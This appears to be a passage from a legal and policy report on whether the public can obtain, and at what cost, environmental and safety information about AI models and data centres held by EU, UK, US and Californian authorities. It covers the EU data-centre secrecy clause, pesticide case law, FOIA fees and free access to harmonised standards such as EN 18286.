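The table shows whether the limit on charges would apply, assuming that the holder has the material and that no exception allows it to refuse. For the state-owned laboratory, "yes" and "probably" hold only if the laboratory is a public authority. The last column covers files that a contractor holds on a ministry's behalf.

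| Material | Private AI developer | State-owned laboratory | Government testing institute | Ministry, through its contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used to train a model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A data centre's water use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit of a model that controls a chemical plant | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Test of attacks on a power grid | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if the test serves an energy or environmental programme |
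| Test of whether a model helps make a pathogen | No | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless it concerns water, crops or wildlife | Unlikely, unless it concerns water, crops or wildlife |
| Log of jailbreak attempts | No | No | No | No |

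## Commercial secrecy, emissions and the data centre dispute

An authority can't charge for refusing a request, but the limit on charges is only useful to the requester if the authority has to release the information. AI developers and data centre operators will often ask authorities to refuse requests on grounds of commercial confidentiality. Since 2024 the EU has relied on this ground to keep the energy and water figures of individual data centres secret.

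### When an authority can refuse

Under the Aarhus Convention, as quoted by Landmark Chambers, an authority may refuse a request if disclosure would harm the confidentiality of commercial or industrial information, but only where a law protects that confidentiality in order to protect a legitimate economic interest. A company has to identify the law, such as a trade secrets act, and explain what it would lose, rather than just mark every page "confidential".

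The company may still fail, because the authority must interpret the ground narrowly and weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. For example, an operator might object to the release of a data centre's annual water use because rivals could estimate the site's size from it. If the planning application already gives the size, the harm is slight, and a drought in the area would strengthen the case for release. The operator would have a better argument for withholding how much computing each customer buys.

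The authority must do this weighing separately for every request. The CJEU established this in case C-266/09, *Stichting Natuur en Milieu* (2010), after Dutch environmental groups asked for the studies behind a decision on how much of a fungicide could remain on lettuce. The court held that lawmakers may set general criteria to help officials, but these cannot replace an examination of each request.

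The convention's Compliance Committee takes the same view. Slovakia's nuclear regulator had a list of "sensitive" information that officials could never release, including information on radioactive waste. The committee found that Slovakia had breached the convention by declaring whole categories secret without requiring officials to consider the public interest.

### The emissions rule

Commercial secrecy does not protect, or only partly protects, information on emissions into the environment. The rule is worded differently in the convention, the EU's 2003 directive and the regulation that applies the convention to EU institutions, including the Commission and its AI Office.

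| Law | Effect on commercial secrecy | Grounds for refusal that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Convention, Article 4(4) | Gives way if the information on emissions is relevant to protecting the environment | The other grounds, but the authority must take into account that the request concerns emissions |
| Directive 2003/4/EC, Article 4(2) | Gives way | Intellectual property, public security and a few others |
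| Regulation 1367/2006, Article 6(1) | Gives way, because the law presumes an overriding public interest | Public security and a few others, including the protection of investigations |

The directive's rule also overrides the exception for people who gave information to an authority voluntarily. AI developers often share material with government testers under voluntary agreements, so they could not use that exception to keep emissions figures secret.

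Intellectual property matters more for AI files. A national authority could still refuse to release emissions data if disclosure would harm the developer's copyright or other intellectual property, but the Commission could not, because the regulation for EU institutions treats intellectual property as a commercial interest, which cannot justify a refusal. If the Commission were investigating the developer for a possible breach of EU law, however, it could refuse in order to protect the investigation.

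### The secrecy clause

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each year on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Equipment running at that power all year would use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. The reports cover total energy use, the amount from back-up generators, water use and waste heat reuse, among other indicators.

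The public sees only totals for each country and for the whole EU. Article 5(5) requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The article classes those figures as commercially confidential under both the 2003 directive and the access law for EU institutions.

The European Commission's December 2023 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), also limited publication to totals but had no such clause. Under it, a journalist could still have asked for one site's figures, and the authority would have had to weigh the request. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, written for the journalism group Investigate Europe, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced the clause to Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Both organisations proposed the same new article in early 2024, and the Commission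 adopted it almost word for word in its final text that March.

Microsoft gave two main reasons for confidentiality in its submission, which Landmark Chambers quotes. It said energy and data traffic figures would show competitors which markets were growing and where to invest. It also said attackers could use a site's bandwidth to work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and could use energy figures to identify strategically important sites.

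The security argument is reasonable for bandwidth but weak for annual water use. Operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year, so a rival would see figures at least four months old, which weakens the competition argument. Microsoft also asked for protection from access requests by "competitors and NGOs", but criticism by an NGO is a very different harm from losing business to a competitor.

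The Commission denied copying industry's text, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). It told Investigate Europe that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. The original proposal did limit the database to totals, but it did not ban the release of individual sites' figures on request. Sources close to the matter said the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures.

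Operators do have a poor record of reporting. About 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. Most operators failed to report even though the Commission had promised to keep their figures secret. Reporting is also a legal duty that governments can enforce.

### Whether the clause is lawful

In Recital 12 of the regulation, the Commission justified the clause on the grounds that the Energy Efficiency Directive, the law behind the database, bars publication of trade secrets and provides for a public database of aggregated figures. It concluded that the site figures must stay confidential. This doesn't follow, because protecting trade secrets does not make every figure a trade secret, and publishing totals does not prevent an authority from answering a request about one site.

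The same directive requires operators to publish information about their own data centres, except for legally protected secrets. An authority could therefore have to refuse a journalist a figure that the operator should already have published on its website. The journalist may do better to ask the operator where it has published the information, and to complain to the national energy regulator if it has not.

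Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, particularly the Aarhus Convention. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. Landmark Chambers also considers the clause inconsistent with the case law, and notes that the Commission did not rely on the convention's security exception.

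A court could uphold the clause by reading it narrowly. Article 5(5) classes the figures as confidential "in accordance with" the directive's article on exceptions, which also contains the emissions rule and the duty to weigh each request. On this reading, the clause establishes only that the figures are commercially sensitive, and authorities must still decide whether to release them. But the clause also provides that authorities "shall keep confidential" all site figures. According to Schmidt and Joyner, a senior Commission official reminded national authorities of this obligation in early 2025.

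If the clause does forbid any weighing, it conflicts with the 2003 directive. The Commission made the clause under its power in the Energy Efficiency Directive to create a rating scheme, which does not obviously let it change the law on environmental information. A requester could raise the conflict in a national court, which could ask the CJEU whether the clause is valid.

Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, raised a similar objection with the Commission itself. The Commission had refused an earlier request on grounds of commercial confidentiality. In February 2026 he asked for data on sites in Greece and, if available, the rest of the EU, with operators' names replaced by numbers. He argued that the figures concerned emissions and that the clause could not override a higher law. The Commission extended its deadline from 16 March to 9 April and then sent a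 detailed response.

Removing names would weaken the argument about competition, but it might not hide a site's identity. A small country may have only one very large data centre, and anyone could recognise it from its energy use. An authority that weighs each request could compromise by grouping such sites together and releasing the rest.

Complaining to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, is cheaper than going to court. In November 2026 she found that the Commission's refusal to release documents on a lithium mining project was maladministration (European Ombudsman, *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application*, 2026). The Commission doesn't have to follow her recommendations, but it has to respond to them publicly.

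### The rating scheme

On 21 September 2026, the Commission published a regulation on energy and water labels for data centres (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, 2026). A database will generate the first labels by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. Anyone will be able to read them for free. Under the draft scheme, as summarised by the law firm Philip Lee, each site's figures stay confidential unless they appear on its label.

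The main grades measure efficiency. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water the site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. An A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and a WUE of 0.1 or less, and a G means a PUE above 1.9 or a WUE above 1.0, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings*.

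These ratios help customers compare sites of different sizes, but they don't tell residents how much a site consumes. Here are two hypothetical data centres:

| | Large site | Small site |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by computing equipment | 1,000 GWh | 10 GWh |
| PUE and grade | 1.15 (A) | 2.0 (G) |
| Total energy use | 1,150 GWh | 20 GWh |
| WUE and grade | 0.1 (A) | 1.2 (G) |
| Total water use | 100 million litres | 12 million litres |

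The large site gets the best grades although it uses more than 50 times as much energy and eight times as much water. A town deciding whether its river can support the large site needs the totals, which Article 5(5) would keep confidential.

The scheme does reduce one of Microsoft's worries. The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), proposed dropping the data traffic indicators that Microsoft had described as useful to competitors and attackers. The Commission explained that the label would not use them and that some operators had difficulty reporting them. But the draft kept the secrecy clause, amending it only to allow the labels.

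In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the environment commissioner to delete the clause, according to Joyner and Schmidt (2026), *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. After the Commission adopted the scheme in September, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to object. They could reject the text but not amend it, according to Adnkronos' *Ue*, an Italian news agency report.

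An objection in the Parliament needs a majority of all members, 361 of 720, which is more than ten times the number who signed the letter. A successful objection would also have been a poor remedy, because it would have blocked the scheme and its labels but left the 2024 clause in force. Neither body appears to have objected by early December.

### The Lighthouse complaint

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom in the Netherlands, has challenged the secrecy under the Aarhus Convention. Its reporters requested the full set of indicators in all 27 EU countries and a sample from the Commission (*Data Centre Silence*, 2026), then complained to the Convention's Compliance Committee at the end of September. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission is in breach in how it makes and applies law, and that the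 labels conceal the strain each site puts on the grid and the water supply.

The complaint argues that the Commission had no technical reason to choose ratios over consumption figures and did so to favour industry, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026). The full complaint was not public when it was filed, according to *Comisia Europeană este acuzată că ascunde consumul uriaș de energie și apă*, a summary of a Politico story by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The Commission did not answer Politico's request for comment.

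The committee must first decide whether the complaint is admissible, meaning it meets the conditions for examination. The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Session Program* (2026) scheduled a meeting for 9 to 13 November, but no decision on the complaint appears to have become public by early December. Even an admissible complaint may take years to resolve. A 2008 complaint about access to the EU's courts led the EU to amend its rules only in 2021.

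Journalists have tried to estimate the missing figures. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) describes a year-long project that covered about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries. The journalists and their partners used commercial data, planning documents and satellite images to estimate that Europe's data centres use 77 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, almost four times the 20.7 terawatt-hours in the Commission's figures for 2025. The two totals cover different areas, and the Commission's includes only sites that reported.

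The estimates are a poor substitute for the real figures. Three Google sites, at Eemshaven and Middenmeer in the Netherlands and Saint-Ghislain in Belgium, had the highest estimated emissions of all operating sites. Google objected that the analysis ignored its purchases of clean energy, but declined to comment on specific estimates. The Commission said it could not comment because it did not know the methods used, although it holds reported figures that could help check the results. A cap on fees also helps little when an authority refuses to release data. A reporter might have paid a few hundred pounds for the official data, but a year of work by journalists in several countries costs far more.

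### The pesticide studies

Companies that sell pesticides must give regulators safety studies, which they pay for and usually want to keep secret. Environmental groups want the studies so they can check whether a product is as safe as the company and the regulator believe, and outsiders want AI test data for the same reason. EU courts have decided several disputes over access to pesticide studies under the emissions rule.

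In *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland and PAN Europe* (2016), case C-673/13 P, two groups asked the Commission for a German assessment of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The Commission withheld details of the chemical's composition and how companies made it. The EU's General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions, ordered disclosure because the details related directly enough to emissions.

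The CJEU overturned that ruling. It held that a link to emissions, even a direct one, is not enough, because otherwise companies would have almost no protection for their secrets. But it interpreted "information on emissions" broadly. The term covers what a product releases, how much, when and where, as long as the release is actual or foreseeable under realistic conditions. It also covers the effects of those emissions on the environment and the information people need to check whether the regulator assessed the emissions correctly.

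The groups lost in 2018, almost eight years after their request. The General Court applied the new definition and decided that the manufacturing details of glyphosate were too remote from emissions, which depend on the finished products that national authorities approve.

The CJEU decided *Bayer CropScience* (2016), case C-442/14, on the same day as the Greenpeace judgment. A Dutch bee protection foundation wanted studies on pesticides containing the insecticide imidacloprid. The court held that both laboratory and field studies can count as information on emissions if they show what happens under realistic conditions. Tests at doses far above those allowed in practice do not count. If only some of the data in a study concerns emissions and the authority can separate it, the emissions rule applies only to that part.

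The General Court went further in two cases against the European Food Safety Authority, *Tweedale v EFSA* and *Hautala v EFSA* (2019). A researcher had asked for toxicity studies on glyphosate, and four members of the European Parliament had asked for cancer studies. EFSA argued that the studies were laboratory tests for hazards and did not concern emissions. The court disagreed because farmers spray glyphosate on fields, so its release is not hypothetical, and the public has an interest in knowing its effects. The court also said that the purpose of the studies mattered more than the conditions in which scientists did them.

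In the glyphosate rulings, the court ordered EFSA to reconsider keeping studies of the chemical's effects secret, but let the Commission withhold details of how companies make it.

### Applying the rulings to data centres

Under these rulings, some data centre figures are easier to obtain than others. Back-up generators burn fuel and produce exhaust on site, so their energy figure probably concerns emissions. Figures for the waste heat that a site releases into the air or a river may well concern emissions too.

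Total electricity use is less certain. Most of the resulting emissions come from power stations elsewhere, and an operator could argue that this is the kind of link the CJEU considered insufficient. A requester could reply that nobody can check a site's carbon footprint without knowing its electricity use. This argument is stronger if an authority relied on a carbon estimate when it approved the site.

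Water use has the weakest claim to count as an emission, because a site that draws water takes something from the environment rather than putting something into it. The volume and temperature of the water a site discharges would qualify more easily. So even if the emissions rule overrode the secrecy clause for some indicators, people worried about a shrinking river would still need the authority to weigh their request under the ordinary rule.

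### Applying the rulings to AI evaluation reports

With an evaluation report, as with a pesticide study, the company usually pays for the work, knows more about the product than the regulator does, and fears that rivals will learn from the results. A requester might argue that the public should be able to check the AI Office's judgement of a Model Report just as it can check EFSA's judgement of glyphosate.

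That argument fails for most AI material because the rulings depend on emissions. The CJEU interpreted a rule about releases into the environment and did not give the public a general right to check regulators' work. Releasing a model puts nothing into the air, water or soil. The emissions rule therefore does not cover a report on whether a model can write a computer virus, and such a report is unlikely to be environmental information at all.

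The rulings could help decide whether the public can see audit results for a model that controls a chemical plant. Suppose that in 3 of 40 test runs with ordinary sensor faults, the model opened a valve and would have discharged untreated waste. Those results concern foreseeable emissions, so the plant's owner could not keep them from the public by claiming commercial secrecy. A run in which testers disabled every safeguard and fed the model impossible readings looks more like a pesticide test at an unrealistic dose. The owner could argue that this run does not concern foreseeable discharges, but a requester could cite the glyphosate cases and reply that it was meant to find the plant's safe limits.

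A developer's figure for training energy raises the same problem as a data centre's electricity use. If a public authority also held the developer's carbon estimate, that would be easier to request because it describes emissions directly.

Public security is a separate ground for withholding information, and none of the three versions of the emissions rule overrides it. An authority could therefore withhold the part of the chemical plant audit that would show an attacker which false reading opens the valve. Pesticide studies rarely raise this problem, but tests of a model's weapons or hacking abilities often do.

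The distinction between effects and recipe would carry over well to a similar rule for AI. Test results show what a model does, while its architecture and training methods show how the developer made it. A rule could require a regulator to release results, except for dangerous details, and let it protect the rest. Some test data would be hard to classify. For example, a transcript of a model's reasoning shows its behaviour but could also help a rival train a copy.

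The EU has already made a change of this kind for food and pesticide safety. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, EFSA publishes the studies that companies submit with their applications, except for details that a company justifies keeping confidential. Readers don't have to request the studies, so they pay no search or redaction charges. Companies keep their intellectual property rights in the studies.

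## Asking regulators for AI safety files

Public bodies now hold safety material from the largest AI developers, but most of it has little to do with the environment. Anyone who wants it therefore usually has to rely on general freedom of information law, which has different fees and exemptions from environmental information law. The EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute would charge nothing for the hypothetical 600-page file. CAISI, their US counterpart, would charge between nothing and about $1,160, depending on who asked. All three could refuse to release much of the file, which is a bigger obstacle than any fee.

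### The EU's AI Office

*Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) governs requests for documents held by the European Commission, including its AI Office. The rules of procedure of the European Commission (2024) confirm that EU citizens, and people and organisations based in a member state, have a right of access. A newspaper based only in New York does not have this right, but the Commission may choose to answer its request.

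Access Info's *European Union Principles on Access to Parliament, Council and Commission Documents*, a campaign group's guide, explains that electronic documents and documents of fewer than 20 pages are free. For longer paper documents, the Commission can charge no more than the cost of copying them. The journalist, the university researcher and the commercial auditor would all pay nothing for the 600 electronic pages, even though staff would spend 20 hours on them. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in complex cases.

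Under the regulation's exceptions, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in the document. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an inspection, investigation or audit, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

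In the invented file, the security exception would probably cover instructions for a cyberattack, and the commercial exception would probably cover the model's architecture. A table of test scores is harder to classify. The developer could argue that rivals would learn where its model is weak, while a requester could reply that developers often publish similar scores when they release a model.

*Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act adds a duty for the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in that work. They must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security, among other things. The Act extends this duty to the documentation that providers of general-purpose models hand over, which should include Model Reports. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the reason as "trustful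 and constructive cooperation" between the authorities.

Article 78 does not make everything a developer sends to the AI Office secret. It requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the 2001 regulation. The article is also meant to protect particular interests, so there is little reason to withhold a page if releasing it would harm none of them.

To refuse a request, the Commission would have to show that release would harm commercial interests, an investigation or another interest the regulation lists. It could argue that developers will write shorter and vaguer reports if journalists can obtain them. That is a real risk, especially as the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the regulation has no exception for it.

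Developers could also argue from the design of the AI Act that lawmakers have already decided how much the public should see. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality, while the public gets a summary of the training content. But lawmakers could have excluded the AI Office from the 2001 regulation, and they didn't.

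A recent vaccine case would also help developers resist disclosure. Chambers' *EU General Court technical vaccine data does not have to be disclosed* reports that the General Court protected technical data that the European Medicines Agency held on BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. Chambers describes this as a rare win for commercial interests, and an appeal is pending. A description of how a developer trained its model is similar to data on how a company makes a vaccine. Test results are more like the pesticide studies discussed earlier, but requesters won access to those studies with the help of the emissions rule, which rarely applies to AI evaluations.

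A formal investigation would weaken the requester's position. EU courts let the Commission presume that releasing the files of certain proceedings, such as merger reviews, would do harm, so officials don't have to examine each document. The Commission would probably claim the same presumption for investigations under the AI Act. In case 1746/2024, however, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission's use of a general presumption of non-disclosure was maladministration.

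That case appears in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026). According to the report, the Commission released 28.5% of the requested documents in full and 48.7% in part, and refused 22.8%. More than half of the exceptions it applied concerned personal data, so many partial releases may have had little more than names removed. An AI safety file would probably be redacted much more heavily.

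Requesters can ask the Commission to review a refusal. In 2025, reviews led to full release of 19.5% of the documents and further partial release of 46.3%. But the exception for investigations and audits made up 21.5% of the exceptions applied on review, compared with 8% at the first stage. Either the Commission rarely reverses refusals based on this exception, or people who receive them are more likely to ask for a review.

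The AI Office's own papers may be just as hard to get. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, has asked the General Court to rule against changes to the Commission's access rules, arguing that they block access to drafts, legal advice and officials' messages. The changes could cover documents such as an official's draft criticism of a Model Report.

### US fees and fee waivers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, so the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to its records. Almost anyone from any country can make a request. Since 1986, the fee has depended partly on who is asking and why.

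Agencies can charge commercial requesters for searching, review and copying. Review means reading the records to decide what to withhold and removing those parts, but not settling general questions of law or policy. Journalists and educational or non-commercial scientific institutions pay only for copying, and their first 100 pages are free. Everyone else pays for searching and copying, with the first two hours of searching and 100 pages of copying free.

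Federal guidelines let agencies bill for an employee's basic pay plus 16%. The table assumes that the employee who handles the 600-page file earns $50 an hour, so the agency charges $58 an hour. It also assumes that copying electronic pages costs nothing.

| Requester | 12 hours of searching | 8 hours of review and redaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| University researcher | $0 | $0 | $0 |
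| Commercial auditor | $696 | $464 | $1,160 |
| Anyone else, such as a local campaigner | $580 | $0 | $580 |

A requester's fee category depends more on how she intends to use the records than on whether she works for a profitable company. A newspaper that sells subscriptions is not a commercial requester when it wants records for a story, but a professor is one when she wants the file for a private consulting client. A freelance journalist can claim the media rate if she has good reason, such as a contract, to expect that a news outlet will publish her work. In *Sack v Department of Defense* (2016), a federal appeals court held that students can claim the educational rate too.

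Under Europe's environmental rules, the auditor would pay much the same as the journalist and would owe nothing after a complete refusal. A US agency, by contrast, can charge for search and review even if it withholds every page, so the auditor could pay $1,160 for 600 fully redacted pages. The agency could also demand the money in advance, since the expected fee is more than $250.

If the agency misses its deadline, normally 20 working days, it generally can't charge for searching, which would cut the auditor's bill to $464. The agency can extend the deadline in unusual circumstances, such as a search through a large volume of records, if it tells the requester.

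The auditor could also wait for others to request the file. Once an agency has released a record and received three requests for it, it must post the record online. Requests from the journalist, the researcher and the local campaigner would be enough, and the auditor could then download the file for free.

FOIA also requires an agency to waive or reduce its fees if disclosure is likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of "the operations or activities of the government" and is not primarily in the requester's commercial interest. The auditor wouldn't qualify if it wanted the file for a client. The journalist and the university researcher wouldn't need a waiver for electronic copies. The waiver would matter most to the campaigner, who could save $580.

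The campaigner might struggle to show that the file reveals something about the government. A CAISI report on its own tests clearly does, but a developer's internal safety file mainly shows what the company did, and an agency could refuse the fee waiver on that basis. The campaigner's best reply would be that the public can't judge CAISI's work without seeing the evidence CAISI had. That argument is strong if CAISI relied on the file when advising other agencies about the model, but weak if nobody there read it.

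### When CAISI can refuse

FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a company. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on food stamp payments to individual shops. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

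Most AI safety files would easily pass that test. Developers guard them closely and share them with CAISI under voluntary agreements, which can include a promise of confidentiality. To withhold a file, the agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, but a developer will usually be able to describe such a harm. If the agency plans to release a file, it normally has to warn the company, which can sue to block the release.

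CAISI's own test results are a better target for a requester. The exemption covers information the government obtains from others, so it protects CAISI's results only as far as they reveal something the company supplied. But if CAISI tests a model under a cooperative research agreement, another law lets it withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years, and by then the model will probably be obsolete.

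### The UK's cost limit

The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so requests for its files fall under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. A central government department can't charge for staff time unless the cost of answering a request exceeds £600. At the official rate of £25 an hour, that allows 24 hours of work.

Only the time spent checking whether the department holds the information, finding it and extracting it counts towards the limit. The 12-hour search in the invented request would count as £300, and the 8 hours of redaction would not count. None of the three requesters would pay for the information the department released, apart from any copying or postage charges.

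If a request exceeds the limit, the department can refuse all of it or offer to answer it for a fee. A request for similar files on two models would take exactly 24 hours, which is within the limit. Adding a third model would bring the search to 36 hours and £900, and the department could refuse to release any of the three files. Sending separate requests close together wouldn't help, because the department can combine similar requests that one person, or several people acting together, make within 60 working days. A researcher could instead ask for two files now and the third about three months later.

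Exemptions are again the main obstacle. Information that a developer supplied in confidence is exempt if the developer could successfully sue the department for releasing it. The law on confidence takes account of the public interest, for example in exposing serious wrongdoing, but a general wish to compare safety tests is unlikely to justify release.

The institute's own results don't come from the developer, so the exemption for information received in confidence protects them less well. The department could still argue that release would harm commercial interests or national security, but it would have to weigh this against the public interest in disclosure. Information that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is exempt without that weighing. If GCHQ helped to design a hacking test, the department could probably withhold the pages about its involvement.

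### California's records exemption

Under California's public records law, state and local bodies can usually charge for copying records but not for searching for them. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court held that the city of Hayward could not charge a lawyers' group for the time staff spent removing exempt parts from police body-camera videos. The city had asked for more than $3,000. Under these rules, all three requesters would pay little or nothing for the 600 electronic pages.

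California's *SB 53* exempts most of what developers send to the state from the public records law. According to the text published by California, the exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports by certain employees under the state's whistleblower rules. The exemption is complete, so officials have no duty to weigh the public interest in seeing an incident report against the developer's secrets.

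The case for secrecy is strongest for whistleblower reports. A company might identify an employee from the details of her report even without her name, which would discourage others from coming forward. Incident reports may describe security holes that the developer hasn't fixed. These reasons weaken over time, but the exemption has no expiry date. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information on incidents, so the public will learn something about how often they happen.

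Some of these reports could become available through the federal government. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can send incident reports and employee reports to federal agencies, and a California exemption doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a FOIA request. The agency could still withhold a developer's confidential information. The state must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security when sending the reports.

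### Records of actual requests

Official statistics don't show how often people have asked for AI safety files, what they paid or what they received. The European Commission received 6,434 initial requests for documents in 2025, and about 360 (5.6%) went to the department that includes the AI Office. That department also deals with telecoms and online platforms, and the Commission doesn't count requests about AI models separately. US and UK statistics likewise group CAISI with the rest of NIST and the UK institute with the rest of its department.

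The one well-known release of AI material from the UK institute's parent department came in 2025, when it gave New Scientist the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, in response to a freedom of information request. The department treated the chatbot's answers as official records, which would help someone who asked for transcripts of the institute's tests. But Kyle had asked about matters such as policy and which podcasts to appear on, so the release didn't risk exposing any developer's secrets.

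The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The complaint was about how openly technical standards under the AI Act are written, not about the safety of any model. Those standards have also been the subject of a separate dispute about price.

### The price of technical standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. National standards bodies have traditionally sold these documents. Harmes-Liedtke, in *Free Access to Harmonised Standards*, puts the usual price at €50 to €200 a copy.

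In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards on toy safety. Three covered chemicals in toys and chemistry sets, and the fourth was a test for nickel. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. The General Court agreed, but in March 2024 the CJEU overturned both that judgment and the Commission's refusal (case C-588/21 P).

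The CJEU reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because they have legal effects. Manufacturers don't normally have to follow them, but those that don't must prove in some other way that their toys are safe, which may be costly. The nickel test was effectively compulsory. Under the rule of law, people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and consumers may need the standard to check whether a product complies. The court concluded that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, which outweighs commercial interests under the 2001 regulation.

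The nonprofits had made their request under the EU institutions' environmental information rules as well as the 2001 regulation, but the CJEU based its decision mainly on the rule of law. Its reasoning therefore applies equally to standards unrelated to pollution, such as those for AI.

The court did not rule on whether the standards are protected by copyright, and standards bodies have used this to keep charging for copies. KAN's *The end of the "paywall" for standards?* reports that DIN, the German standards body, lets people read 446 harmonised standards online for free but charges for downloads and printing. That is about 12% of the 3,614 harmonised standards in early 2026. SIS, the Swedish standards body, sets similar conditions in its *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards* and requires readers to register.

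Since January 2025, Slovenia's standards institute has used government funding to supply all harmonised European standards free to anyone who asks, according to Harmes-Liedtke. He warns that without such funding, free access could threaten smaller institutes, some of which depend heavily on sales. KAN reports that DIN's publishing arm has not yet seen a financial loss, partly because it interprets the ruling narrowly.

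In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended free access to some international standards in a case about cigarettes (C-155/24). EU law limits cigarette emissions and refers to methods published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for measuring them. A Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking wanted to check whether cigarettes on sale complied, and the court ruled that the foundation must have free access to those methods. IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* (2026) adds that the EU must pay for the access because its lawmakers chose to rely on the standards.

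Standards bodies see the ruling as support for their approach. *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* (2026), from the two main European bodies, emphasises that the court again left copyright untouched. Read-only access may satisfy the ruling for someone checking a single measurement, but it is less clearly adequate for a researcher who needs to compare hundreds of requirements with a company's documents, because she has no copy of her own to search or annotate.

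ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are challenging the Commission in court over the disclosure of standards that they wrote and European bodies adopted. According to *Uncertainty in standardisation*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), the Commission interprets the 2024 judgment as covering these standards too. The two organisations sued in December 2024 (case T-631/24). They argue that the Commission did not consult them, assess whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, or consider the harm to international relations (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

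The case was still pending in March 2026. The April ruling seems to weaken the second complaint, since the court required free access to ISO standards. But those were standards that EU law directed manufacturers to use, and ISO and IEC could argue that people have less need to read an international standard that companies can choose to ignore.

### Whether EN 18286 is free to read

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance with the Act. A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control its work, such as rules on who approves product changes and what records staff keep. The Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to have one.

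According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision on it in the Official Journal. The German version is on sale from €149.80 (DIN, 2026).

The 2024 judgment gives people in the EU a strong claim to read EN 18286 for free, because it is now a harmonised standard with legal effects. Its number has no ISO or IEC prefix, so the dispute with those organisations should not delay access. Slovenia's offer covers all harmonised European standards, which should include this one. Readers can also ask the Commission for a copy under the 2001 regulation, and the Commission would find it hard to justify a refusal. It is less clear whether the read-only portals in Germany and Sweden include the standard yet.

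The journalist would learn from a free copy of the standard what procedures a company should have, but not whether it follows them. The judgment doesn't help her get the company's own records, because it depends on the standard being part of the law. A Model Report imposes no rules, so a requester would need another overriding public interest, such as a serious danger to the public that the report would reveal.

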